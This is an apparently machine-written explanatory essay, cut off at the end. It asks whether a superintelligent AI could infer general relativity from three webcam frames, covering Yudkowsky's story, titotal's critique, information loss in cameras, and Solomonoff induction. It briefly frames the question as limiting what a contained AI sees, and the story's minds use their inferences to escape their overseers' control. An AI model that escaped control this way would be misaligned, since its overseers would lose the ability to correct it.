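# Could a sufficiently capable AI infer physics and other hidden facts from images?

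## The claim that three frames of a falling apple could suggest general relativity

An old question in the theory of inference is how much a mind can learn about the world from a small amount of sensory data. In writing about artificial intelligence, the question is usually whether a machine far more intelligent than any person could work out the laws of physics, or other facts that nobody had meant to show it, from a few images. The answer matters to a developer who hopes to keep a dangerous system safe by limiting what it sees, because the developer needs to know how much the system could learn from the little it does see.

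A much-quoted version of the claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *That Alien Message*, a short story published in May 2008 that also makes an argument, he wrote that a superintelligent machine watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

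### The story and its argument

The story takes place on an Earth where the average person would score 140 on our IQ scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one every 1.005 seconds, each by a factor of exactly 256. The stars are scattered across the galaxy, yet the light from their changes reaches Earth at these regular intervals. Each change carries one bit of information (brighter or dimmer), and something is sending Earth a long string of these bits.

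The first 96 bits already show that the string is not compressed. The second group of 32 bits differs from the first in only 7 places, and the third from the second in 9, while random groups would differ in about 16. After about five hours, at the 16,385th bit, the string starts to repeat approximately, as a picture sent row by row would, because each row looks much like the one above. So the scientists infer a grid with 512 cells to a row and 32 bits to a cell. The 32 bits fall into four groups of 8, which could be four colours. When the stars stop, after a month and a half, Earth has 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits (32 × 512 × 256), which is about half a megabyte.

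After years of work, two theories remain. In the first, the grid is a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. In the second, it encodes a cellular automaton, an array of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists show the first 32 rows to bright students who have never seen the data, and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

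Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits rule out the automaton theories, because it looks nothing like the next step of any of them, but it fits the five-dimensional scene with the objects slightly moved. The physicists now have to explain that motion, but two snapshots give only one displacement per object and cannot show whether anything is speeding up, as Arthur Frost points out in *That Alien Message The Animation* (2024), an adaptation that Yudkowsky reviewed. With the third grid, the physicists can calculate second derivatives (accelerations, in this case), and they have to make major revisions to their equations. The fourth adds little, since third derivatives turn out not to matter. The fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as the physicists expect.

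Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He argues, roughly, that half a megabyte is a lot of data, for three reasons. The laws of a universe can be short even if the universe is enormous, so there may not be much to find. Mathematicians often build tools before anyone has a use for them, as Riemann did with the geometry of curved spaces that Einstein later needed. And a fast enough mind could give each frame the equivalent of ten years' work by a whole civilisation.

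A story cannot show that the grids could be decoded, because its author decided what was in them. Readers who commented on *That Alien Message* also objected that the people in the story come to the grids with senses, a planet and thousands of years of physics from their own universe, all of which they can adapt, whereas a machine whose entire experience is three frames has nothing to adapt. Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that minds that had never seen a three-dimensional scene projected onto a flat surface would still think of the possibility, because their mathematicians would have invented vector spaces and projections anyway. This explains how they would have the mathematics, but it explains less well how they would know which piece of it to try first.

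### The wording of the claim

Yudkowsky's webcam claim is more qualified than its reputation suggests. He wrote that a "Bayesian superintelligence, hooked up to a webcam, would invent General Relativity as a ..." by "the third frame of a falling apple". The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but it would still be "under direct consideration". He added that the machine might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw "the statics of a bent blade of grass", meaning the balance of forces that holds a drooping blade in its curve.

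"Bayesian" describes a method of comparing hypotheses, which are candidate accounts of how the observed data came about. Each hypothesis has a prior, its probability before the data come in. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The most convenient form of Bayes' rule, given in *Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016), is that prior odds times likelihood ratio equals posterior odds.

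Suppose a machine has measured an apple's height in three frames and is judging whether the apple is speeding up or moving at a steady speed. Its prior odds on acceleration are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. It then finds that the apple moved further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. An accelerating apple would give that result, say, 80% of the time, and a steady one 10% of the time because of blur and rounding. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8, which makes the posterior odds 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, and raises the probability of acceleration to about 67%.

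Base-2 logarithms turn this multiplication into addition and measure evidence in bits, with one bit doubling the odds. The machine began at −2 bits, gained 3 from the measurement and finished at +1. A bit of evidence differs from a binary digit of data. A file can hold millions of digits that both hypotheses predict equally well, and each such digit has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it carries no evidence between them. Both hypotheses and their priors had to be specified before the third frame could change the odds, because the rule does not generate hypotheses.

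### The limit that Yudkowsky accepts

Yudkowsky agrees that finite data limits what anyone can deduce, even in theory. He writes that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a redundant message cannot convey more than its compressed version. He adds that a bit carries no information about a quantity if its correlation with that quantity is exactly zero across all the worlds the reasoner thinks probable.

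The word "expected" matters in the first of these. Suppose that hypotheses holding a share p of the probability predict that the next star will brighten, and the rest predict that it will dim. With probability p the star brightens and a share 1 − p is eliminated; with probability 1 − p it dims and a share p is eliminated. The expected loss is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at one half when p is one half. If p is only 1/8, a brightening star would eliminate seven eighths of the probability, but that outcome is unlikely, and the expected loss is about 22%. At the best possible rate, 30 bits pick out one hypothesis from a billion equally likely ones, so by this measure a grid of four million bits is hardly a limitation.

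Redundancy and zero correlation seem to be the tighter constraints for a webcam. One reader of the story argued that a video of a falling rock is about equally likely to come from many different alien species, so a machine could not deduce human psychology from it, however many bits the video contained. Another replied that the video might still reveal other things, such as the strength of the planet's gravity, the density of its air and, from lens flare, something about the camera.

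Yudkowsky argues that the limit on what can be inferred from sensory information is very high. He places it at Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, and says that nothing the people in his story do begins to approach it. He would like to say that nobody, "not even a Bayesian superintelligence", will ever come remotely close to using sensory information efficiently, but he does not trust his ability to set limits on such a mind. He would still bet money on it, though not at very extreme odds. A shortage of bits does not refute the webcam claim, but showing that some machine could do what the claim describes would take a different argument.

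### Newton's gravity and Einstein's

Newton held that any two masses attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier body, but a heavier body is also harder to accelerate, and the two effects cancel. Everything near the ground therefore falls with the same acceleration, about 9.8 metres per second per second if air resistance is negligible, and the distance fallen grows with the square of the time. In Newton's theory the force acts instantly over any distance, and the theory doesn't explain how it is transmitted.

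Einstein took the cancellation as a clue. Yudkowsky retells the reasoning in *Einstein's Speed* (2008), the post just before the story. If the mass that resists acceleration always equals the mass that gravity pulls on, gravity ought to be a kind of inertia. In general relativity, matter and energy curve spacetime (space and time treated as a single four-dimensional whole), and a freely falling body follows the straightest path that the curvature allows. The Earth follows such a path around the Sun, and so does a falling apple. Gravitational influences travel at the speed of light. Where gravity is weak and speeds are low, general relativity and Newton's theory predict almost the same motions. The classic tests that distinguish them measure tiny effects. The long axis of Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory can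 explain, and starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds.

Yudkowsky sketches a route from the apple to general relativity in *Changing the Definition of Science* (2008), an earlier post in the same series. The machine sees that position varies with the square of time, invents calculus and generalises to Newton's laws. It notices that those laws involve action at a distance and looks for alternatives in which influences spread locally. That leads it to a hypothetical speed limit and to physics that looks the same to every observer moving within that limit. Finally, it considers that general relativity "might be worth testing".

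Only the first step in that chain uses the apple. The later steps depend on a sense of what a good physical law should look like. The story of Einstein is meant to show how much a reasoner can work out with such a sense, and to some extent it does. Yudkowsky says that Einstein used the anomaly in Mercury's orbit only at the end, as a check. But in the same post he explains that Einstein had learned what kind of law to expect by studying the other laws of physics, including Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, which contain a fixed speed of light. Yudkowsky calls this induction from data that Einstein already had. Einstein needed very little data about gravity because he had a great deal of data about the rest of physics, which a machine with only three frames of an apple would lack.

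### Four things the claim could mean

People who argue about the passage are often arguing about different claims. At least four are in play:

1. General relativity is somewhere on the machine's list of candidate theories.
2. It ranks high on that list.
3. Images hold far more usable information than people get out of them.
4. What a machine could get out of them is enough to act on.

Yudkowsky's words about the webcam support the first, modest reading. "Under direct consideration" and "might be worth testing" describe general relativity as a candidate, and he explicitly allows Newtonian mechanics to rank above it. The strength of this claim depends on how many theories the machine is considering. If it enumerates every possible theory, general relativity is on its list before it sees any apple, and the claim is true but nearly trivial. The claim is stronger if the machine can attend to only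 a few theories at a time. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky argues that merely to think of the right theory, Einstein must already have had enough evidence to single it out among all the possible ones, and that he would have needed only a little more to be nearly certain. By that standard, a theory on a short list already has most of the evidence it needs to rank high, so even the modest reading is a substantial claim.

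In a 2023 critique, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal set out to refute the high-rank reading, stating it as two claims. The first is that a superintelligence that had seen only three frames of a falling apple would give high probability to Newtonian mechanics, including the inverse-square law of gravity. The second is that after one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass, it would give a "decently high likelihood" to general relativity. The first claim is a fair extrapolation, since Yudkowsky names Newtonian mechanics as the likely front-runner and his sketch of the route goes through Newton's laws. The second goes further than Yudkowsky, who wrote only that the machine "might guess" the theory. An early reader of the story interpreted it similarly, taking Yudkowsky's reasoning to imply that general relativity should be the most probable theory after a picture of bent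 grass, and proposed testing this on simplified versions of Solomonoff induction.

titotal acknowledges the weaker interpretation, on which the machine merely invents the equations while playing with mathematics, and sets it aside because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce Newton's equations without having deduced anything. That seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves the first reading standing.

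The story as a whole is an argument for the third reading, which does not depend on the apple. Frost's adaptation omits the webcam sentence and bases the case on about sixteen million bits in four grids and the assumption that simple mathematical regularities lie behind the data, which the original leaves mostly in the background. titotal accepts part of this reading too, agreeing that a first image rules out a huge range of possible worlds, but holds that the returns from further frames diminish fast.

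The fourth reading is that the machine could use what it learned from the frames "to achieve things", which titotal treats as the deciding test. Yudkowsky's story also depends on this reading, since the humans use what they have inferred to escape the aliens' control. It is the most demanding of the four, because a theory can be on the list, and even near the top, while the machine still lacks the particular facts about its surroundings that it would need to use the theory.

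## How much an image says about a given question

A camera discards much of the information about a scene before it writes the file of numbers that an AI analyzes. The information that remains limits what any analysis can find out, however intelligent the analyst. This limit depends on the question, and even a very large file may contain almost no information about a particular one.

### From the scene to the file

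Light from the scene first passes through a lens, which projects three dimensions onto a flat sensor. Whatever lies behind the apple leaves no direct trace, and depth can be inferred only from cues such as perspective and shading. Because light is a wave, even a perfect lens spreads each point into a small disc, so the finest detail never reaches the sensor. The sensor then adds up the light over the exposure, perhaps a thirtieth of a second, so movement during that time appears as blur.

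Light contains a mixture of wavelengths, and a colour camera reduces that mixture to three numbers (red, green and blue). Two materials that reflect quite different wavelengths can therefore look identical in the file. Each point on the sensor measures only one of the three colours, because a mosaic of filters covers the sensor, usually with two green, one red and one blue in every 2 × 2 block. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a survey of phone cameras, explains that the camera's software estimates the two missing values from neighbouring points. Two thirds of the values in the finished picture are therefore interpolated, and they add no information to the measured third.

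The measurements are also noisy. Photons arrive at random, so a point that collects 10,000 on average will vary by about 100 (the square root), or 1%, from one exposure to the next. In dim light, with 100 photons, the variation is 10%. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) lists two further sources of noise, thermal noise in the pixels and "read" noise from the circuits that turn charge into a number. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (Bammey, Nikoukhah and colleagues, 2021) models the variance of a raw value as A + Bu, where u is the value without noise and A and B are constants. The noise at neighbouring points is independent until interpolation, which computes neighbouring values from some of the same measurements.

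Raw values typically have 10 to 14 bits each, according to *NeRF in the Dark* (2021), a paper on reconstructing scenes from noisy raw photographs. The software rescales the colours, clips anything above the maximum, and applies a curve that gives more of the available levels to dark regions. The curve alone would lose no information, since anyone who knew it could undo it. Clipping and rounding are irreversible. After clipping, a lamp and the sun may both become pure white, and rounding to 8 bits leaves 256 levels where a 12-bit sensor had 4,096.

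The last step is compression. JPEG, the most common lossy format for photographs, divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern, so many of the faint, fine ones become zero. The encoder may also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, which *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists as part of the standard pipeline.

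These steps also leave traces in the image. Bammey and colleagues built test images by processing one raw photograph in two ways and splicing the results together. The spliced region showed the right content but had the kinds of mismatch that forensic software looks for, such as the wrong noise level or a misaligned compression grid. So an image file also holds information about the camera, most of which a person looking at the picture would never notice.

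### Raw bits and noise

An uncompressed 640 × 480 colour frame has 307,200 pixels, each with three 8-bit values, for a total of 7,372,800 bits. Three such frames have about 22 million bits, more than five times as many as the first grid in Yudkowsky's story.

A good part of this total cannot be about the scene. If the sensor has one measuring point per pixel, it took only 307,200 measurements, which at 12 bits each come to about 3.7 million bits. The finished frame is twice that size because the software padded it with interpolated values. (Many sensors have more points than the video has pixels, and then the software throws measurements away instead.)

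Some of what remains is noise, and entropy gives a way to count it. The entropy of a quantity X is the average number of bits needed to record its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of the value x and the sum runs over all possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads seven times out of eight has an entropy of about 0.54 bits, because its result is usually no surprise. For noise that follows a bell curve (Gaussian noise) with a standard deviation of σ grey levels, the entropy is close to log₂(σ√(2πe)), or log₂(4.13σ).

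With a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, this comes to log₂(2 × 4.13), or about 3 bits, so about 3 of the 8 bits in each value record only noise. Over 921,600 values, that makes 2.8 million bits a frame if the noise in every value is independent. But two thirds of the values are interpolated and get their noise from their neighbours, so the true figure may be closer to 0.9 million, the contribution of the measured third. These bits carry no information about the apple, and lossless compression cannot remove them.

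### Mutual information

Subtracting the noise still doesn't tell us how much of the file bears on a particular question. That quantity is the mutual information between the question Q and the image Y, the average number of bits by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the answer:

I(Q; Y) = H(Q) − H(Q | Y)

Here H(Q) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the image, and H(Q | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing it.

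Suppose a machine must determine whether daylight or a lamp is lighting a room, and it assigns equal probability to each, so H(Q) is 1 bit. Three quarters of daylit pictures have a bluish cast, as do a quarter of lamplit ones. With or without the cast, the picture leaves the machine 75% confident in one answer, with 0.81 bits of uncertainty remaining. Checking for the cast therefore provides 0.19 bits, whether the cast covers a hundred pixels or a million.

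Swapping the roles of question and image gives the same number, I(Q; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Q). For a single binary digit B, this becomes I(Q; B) = H(B) − H(B | Q). The entropy of a binary digit cannot exceed 1 and the second term cannot be negative, so one digit supplies at most one bit of information on average. Yudkowsky's limit of half the remaining probability is the special case where every hypothesis predicts the digit with certainty, which makes the second term zero. If hypotheses holding a share p of the probability predict a 1, the information is then −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Both this and the expected loss of probability peak when p is one half. Hypotheses about a noisy camera predict each digit only with some probability, so the digit supplies less information.

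The information an image gives about a question also cannot exceed H(Q), the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the image. In *Information-driven design of imaging systems*, Pinkard, Kabuli and colleagues (2024) work through a case where the object is either one point of light or two close together, each half as bright, with equal probability. The image can supply at most 1 bit about which it is, however many pixels the camera has. At 1 bit the best possible classifier is always right, and at 0 bits it is right half the time. Blur alone would not prevent a correct answer, since without noise even two very close points would leave a slightly different pattern from one. Blur and noise together reduce the information, and a blurry image with little noise can contain more information about the answer than a sharp image with a lot of noise.

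Pinkard and colleagues also measured how far total information can exceed relevant information. They simulated cameras without lenses, which record a scrambled pattern for software to decode, and used them to sort objects into ten classes. At 8 bits a pixel, a 32 × 32 image takes up 8,192 bits. They measured about 0.3 bits of information about the scene per pixel, or about 307 bits in all. Naming one class in ten takes at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, roughly a hundredth of that total. Yet optical designs that captured similar totals differed in how accurately a neural network could classify their images, so it also mattered which information the camera kept.

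A question about physics has the same structure, except that H(Q) depends on how probable each theory was beforehand. Twenty-two million bits are plenty if they include the relevant ones, but we can't tell from the file's size whether they do.

### What further analysis can add

The data processing inequality states that no analysis of an image can yield more information about the scene than the image contains. If S is the scene, Y is the image and Z is anything computed from the image, including a superintelligence's conclusions, then I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; Y), where I is mutual information.

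The proof is short. What Y and Z together reveal about S can be divided up in two ways:

I(S; Y) + I(S; Z | Y) = I(S; Z) + I(S; Y | Z)

The second term on the left is the information Z adds about S once Y is known, which is zero because Z came from Y alone. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(S; Z) cannot exceed I(S; Y). The same argument applies to each stage inside the camera, so no later processing can restore information that the lens or the rounding removed.

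A program can turn a blurred face into a sharp one without breaking this rule, because it uses knowledge of other faces from its training. That knowledge is part of the prior. Pinkard and colleagues warn that neural networks can produce convincing detail that is wrong. A machine with a good prior may need very few bits from the image, which is consistent with the inequality, but someone then has to explain where the prior came from.

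Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the classical measures assume an observer who can compute without limit. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short key into a long string of digits. An observer with unlimited computing power could find the key and see that the string contains hardly anything more. To any realistic observer without the key, the string looks like pure noise. Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity as a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and argue that computation can increase it. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in board games from the rules alone.

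This supports Yudkowsky's argument. Two minds can learn very different amounts from the same three frames, and a faster one may find structure that people would take for noise. But the rules AlphaZero had already implied the structure it found. If two different rooms would produce the same frames with the same probabilities, more computing power cannot reveal which room the camera was in.

### Why later frames add less

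A message is redundant when part of it can be predicted from the rest. In *That Alien Message*, only 7 of 32 bits change between the first two groups. Someone who expected each bit to match its counterpart with a probability of 25/32 would need about 24 bits, on average, to record the second group instead of 32. Better predictions save more bits, and successive frames of a still room are very predictable.

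For two frames, the information divides as follows:

I(S; Y₁, Y₂) = I(S; Y₁) + I(S; Y₂ | Y₁)

The second frame contributes only information that the first lacks. An exact copy adds nothing, but a frame of the same scene with fresh noise adds a little, because it allows a better estimate of each pixel's brightness.

If a machine's initial uncertainty about the true brightness of a patch of wall is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels, and each frame measures that brightness with independent noise with a standard deviation of 2, then k frames supply ½ log₂(1 + k × 20²/2²), or ½ log₂(1 + 100k), bits of information. The first frame supplies 3.3 bits, the second adds 0.5 and the third 0.3. titotal asks what frame 21 adds to the first 20, and what frame 2001 adds to the first 2,000. On these assumptions, the answers are about 0.035 bits and 0.0004 bits. The first 2,000 frames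 together supply less than 9 bits about the patch's brightness.

A frame adds more information when it shows a change that a viewer could not have predicted from the earlier frames. The apple's third frame does this, as the third grid did in the story, because it is the first that can show acceleration. The diminishing returns that titotal describes begin once the remaining frames look as expected.

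### Adding up faint traces

titotal argues that the theoretical limits are misleading because real data is so often useless for the purpose. In a pitch-black room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera will tell you little more than a Game Boy camera. At three 8-bit values a pixel, the larger file would have 9.6 billion bits, and its mutual information with the contents of the room would be practically zero.

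Yudkowsky's reply, in effect, is that any bit with "the tiniest correlation" to something in the environment carries information about it. Even the capped camera's black frame carries some information, though mostly about the camera itself. Thermal noise grows with temperature, for example, so the frame could reveal how warm the sensor is. The reply matters in practice only if many tiny correlations add up, which depends on the errors.

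Suppose a lamp in the next room brightens every pixel by 0.02 grey levels, a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation σ, and the AI can predict the image without the lamp. The effect is too small to detect in a single pixel, but if the errors are independent, the average of N measurements has a standard error of σ/√N. With 10,000 measurements, the standard error is 0.02, as large as the effect. With 307,200, one for each pixel of a single frame, it falls to 0.0036, less than a fifth of the effect. Researchers have recovered sound and a person's pulse from video by similarly pooling small changes.

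Now suppose that the camera's black level, the value it assigns to complete darkness, is too high by 0.05 in every pixel, and the machine does not correct for this. The typical error becomes √(σ²/N + 0.05²), and the 0.05² term does not shrink as N grows.

| Measurements averaged | Error with independent noise only | Error with a shared offset of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
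| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.054 |
| 307,200 (one frame) | 0.0036 | 0.050 |
| 307,200,000 (a thousand frames) | 0.0001 | 0.050 |

With the offset, a thousand frames are no better than one, and the lamp stays hidden. Even slightly correlated errors limit how much averaging helps. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.001, the error of the average never falls below 0.063 grey levels, which is the error a thousand independent measurements would give.

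A wrong black level can be corrected using a picture taken with the lens cap on. Astronomers take such frames and subtract them from their other images. This requires that someone put the cap on and that the AI can identify which picture was taken that way.

Rounding can also produce the same error in every frame. A patch with a true brightness of 100.3 and no noise is recorded as 100 each time, so averaging never recovers the 0.3. With noise of 2 grey levels, the recorded values scatter and their average approaches 100.3, so some noise helps. JPEG compression also rounds, and if its rounding steps are much coarser than the noise, a faint pattern becomes zero in every frame and averaging can't recover it.

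titotal gives an example from physics. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons, roughly ten billion times as much. If the wind were random and independent from one video to the next, averaging would need about ten billion squared, or 10²⁰, videos merely to bring the error down to the size of the effect. And the wind is not independent in that sense. The apples themselves may alter the flow of air so that it nudges them together slightly in every video, which titotal says would make the two pulls "literally impossible" to distinguish. For averaging alone, that is correct. A machine could subtract the effect of the air if it had a good enough model of it, but the model would have to be accurate to within a few trillionths of a newton.

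## Ranking every possible theory by simplicity

A machine with a good prior needs very little data, so it matters a lot where the prior comes from. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed a prior that covers every world a computer could simulate. His method, Solomonoff induction, also supplies the hypotheses, which Bayes' rule alone does not. Yudkowsky treats this ideal method as the limit on inference, and defenders of the webcam claim often appeal to it.

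### How the method works

In Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis is a computer program that prints a string of 0s and 1s. The data, such as a webcam's video file, are a string of the same kind. The procedure, which Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, comes down to four steps:

1. List every possible program.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits.
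3. Run them all, and discard any program whose output contradicts the data so far.
4. Predict the next bit by comparing the total weight of the surviving programs that print a 0 next with the total weight of those that print a 1.

A program's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. For a program of L bits, that chance is 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight.

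Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only three programs survive. A 10-bit program alternates forever. A 13-bit program and a 15-bit program both print 010101 and then a 1. Their weights are in the ratio 32 to 4 to 1, so the method gives a probability of 32/37, or 86%, to the next bit being a 0. If a 0 does come, only the alternating program is left. (In the real procedure there are always infinitely many survivors, most of them long and with tiny weights.)

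A hypothesis can also be a program that computes probabilities, which allows for camera noise. Its weight is then 2^−K, where K, its description length, is the length of the shortest program that computes the same probabilities. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter later combined Solomonoff induction with a rule for choosing actions and named the resulting ideal agent AIXI.

### What the error bound promises

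Suppose that the data come from some computable probability distribution μ. For each bit, take the difference between the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to a 1 and the true probability under μ, and square it. Solomonoff proved that the expected total of these squares, over an endless sequence, is finite. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the limit as

(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

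which is about 0.35 × K(μ).

The proof uses the fact that μ is itself one of the hypotheses. The mixture of all hypotheses therefore assigns any data at least 2^−K(μ) times the probability that μ assigns them (up to a constant factor that depends on the programming language). So the natural logarithm of μ's probability divided by the mixture's is at most K(μ) × ln 2. The expected value of that logarithm is a sum with one term for each bit, and each term is at least twice the expected squared error on that bit. The total expected squared error is therefore at most half of K(μ) × ln 2.

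If one kilobyte (8,000 bits) were enough to describe everything that determines a video, this guarantee would keep the total squared error below about 2,800. The machine could then treat at most about 11,000 predictable bits as coin tosses, with an error of one half on each, out of the 22 million bits in three frames.

But the bound limits only prediction errors, so the program with the most weight may not contain the true laws. If two programs always make the same predictions, no data can change their relative weights, and the bound holds whichever of them is true. Rathmanner and Hutter accept this, arguing that only predictions matter for making decisions.

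They also use an example to show that a good predictor may need to understand little. Suppose a sequence repeats one complicated picture forever, and the picture takes about a million bits to describe. After one copy, the method makes very few further errors, because "print that again" is a short instruction. It would predict the images from a webcam pointed at a motionless apple equally well, without any theory of what an apple is.

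### What "under consideration" could mean

Suppose that general relativity takes 20 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, and that both theories assign the same probability to each frame of a video. Before the AI sees the video, general relativity is less probable by a factor of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The likelihood ratio is 1, so general relativity is still about a million times less probable after the video, whether it has three frames or three million.

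In one sense this theory is under consideration all along, because Solomonoff induction gives every computable hypothesis some weight before any data arrive.

In a stricter sense, whether general relativity is under "direct consideration" depends on how far down the list of theories the machine can look. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most N theories can each have a probability of 1/N or more, and a theory with probability 1/N must be among the top N. If Newton's theory has a probability of 10%, a rival 20 bits longer has a probability of about one in ten million. A machine that could examine ten million theories in order of probability would be sure to reach it, while a physicist with time for four or five probably would not.

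The 20 bits are only an illustration, and readers of titotal's critique disagreed about which theory is longer. One argued that general relativity might be as simple as Newton's theory, or simpler, because Einstein's field equations take only a few symbols and a mind that had spent lifetimes on curved geometry would find them as natural as we find flat space. In this reader's view, Newton's formula looks shorter partly because we don't count the symbols needed to specify flat space. titotal replied that the compact equations become ugly when expanded, and that a programmer simulating a falling apple would use neither theory, only a constant downward force. But he granted that general relativity could be the simplest account for someone who knew everything Einstein knew.

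The same reader objected that titotal was confusing a law with the code that solves it. That is a fair point about how physicists judge elegance, but in Solomonoff induction the hypothesis is the program that outputs the pixels, so the code that solves the equations adds to its length. That code can be crude and extremely slow, because Solomonoff induction doesn't penalize running time.

### The kilobyte argument

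Another reader thought titotal was treating the superintelligence too much like a clever human doing a modelling exercise. The reader proposed AIXI as a better guide and guessed that general relativity or quantum field theory would take less than a kilobyte of code. If so, the couple of megabytes in the images would be more than enough data.

The argument has a basis in counting. There are fewer than 2⁸⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 8,000 bits. A program unrelated to the data has a 2^−N chance of matching N unpredictable bits by luck. After 9,000 such bits, the expected number of lucky matches is below 2^−999, so any program this short that still fits must have captured some real pattern.

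Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimated that the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages as a computer program, or 20,000 bytes. He conjectured that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, or 2,000 bytes. He called these figures a rule-of-thumb guess and warned that the combined theory is probably inconsistent as it stands. Even so, the premise that the laws are short seems sound, since 2,000 bytes is close to the reader's kilobyte and even 20,000 is far below the size of one frame.

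The weak point is the word "unpredictable". As the previous section explained, a frame's raw bits are mostly noise, redundancy or facts about something else. A rival theory of the apple's fall can also match the frames without luck. For an apple near the ground, a program with a constant downward force makes the same predictions as Newton's theory and Einstein's, so more megabytes of the same scene will not eliminate it.

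### Bridge rules

To output a video, a program that simulates a universe also needs a bridge rule, the part of the hypothesis that specifies how a world with the simulated laws produces the particular pixels observed. A third reader replied to the kilobyte argument that bridge rules would make up most of the description length. To arrive at Newtonian gravity, AIXI would also have to infer that a camera is taking a picture on an Earth-sized planet that has apples. AIXI penalizes each bit equally, whether it describes laws or bridge rules, so the reader guessed that it would put most of its probability on worlds with more complicated laws than Newton's and simpler bridge rules.

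If a world with odd laws needs 3,000 more bits than the real world to describe its physics but 5,000 fewer to describe its bridge rule, ranking by simplicity makes it 2²⁰⁰⁰ times more probable than the real one.

Leaving the length of the bridge rule out of the ranking would be worse. Hutter considers a program that writes the whole numbers in binary, starting with 1, 10, 11 and 100. The program is tiny, and the resulting string contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe. But specifying where that record is in the string takes as many bits as writing it out. Hutter therefore adds the length of the program that generates the universe to the length of a second program that extracts an observer's observations. His standard example of an observer is a video camera.

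He applies the same calculation to the history of astronomy. An Earth-centred model describes what astronomers see almost directly, while a Sun-centred model needs an extra conversion to the view from Earth. The Sun-centred model ranks higher only if its simpler motions save more bits than the conversion adds, after also counting the bits each model needs to correct the observations it gets wrong.

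So the dispute depends on how long the bridge rule for a webcam would be. The reader who proposed the kilobyte argument doubted that it would be very long. The reader suggested that it might need a hundred or a thousand components, each about as complex as Newtonian physics, which might all fit in a megabyte. The reader also thought AIXI might plausibly need a gigabyte of video, but would have been puzzled by an estimate of a terabyte.

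These figures weaken the original claim considerably. A megabyte is 8 million bits. With a K(μ) of that size, the error bound allows the machine to treat 11 million predictable bits as coin tosses, which is half of all the bits in three frames. A gigabyte of uncompressed video at the same resolution is about 1,100 frames, or 36 seconds at 30 frames a second. Learning physics from 36 seconds of video would be astonishing, but it is a different claim from learning it from three frames.

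Hutter's paper suggests that the bridge rule can be much shorter. If a program simulates the entire universe from the beginning, the planet, the apple and the camera appear in the simulation without any extra description, and the bridge rule only has to specify where to look. Hutter estimates that picking out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and one person among seven billion takes another 33, for a total of 111 bits.

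The true figure for a webcam would be higher, because the bridge rule must also specify which way the camera points and how its file format works. If chance events helped determine that this apple would exist, the full description must also include their outcomes. Still, this is probably the best argument that an ideal reasoner would favour the real laws, because a simpler physics would not produce apples by itself. One reader similarly argued that a purely Newtonian world could not contain apples or grass as we know them, since both depend on chemistry.

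titotal answered that his own sample pictures of an apple and some grass came from graphics software, whose code contained neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity. Another reader replied that such software is far more complicated than physics. By the standard of description length this may well be right, odd as it sounds, because the ideal charges for every line of the graphics program and nothing for billions of years of simulated cosmic history.

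### Lookup tables and programming languages

Some readers raised the more basic objection that the law of the universe might simply be that these pixels appear in this order. Such a lookup table would fit the data perfectly without explaining it.

In the simplest case, a program contains the data word for word. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that such a program is at least as long as the data, so Solomonoff induction gives more weight to a theory that compresses the data, provided the theory saves more bits than it takes to state.

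With three frames, a table of the apple's motion lists three heights. A law of constant acceleration also needs three numbers (a starting height, a starting speed and an acceleration), and the description must include the law itself. The law is therefore the shorter description only with more frames, unless something else in the picture fixes one of those numbers.

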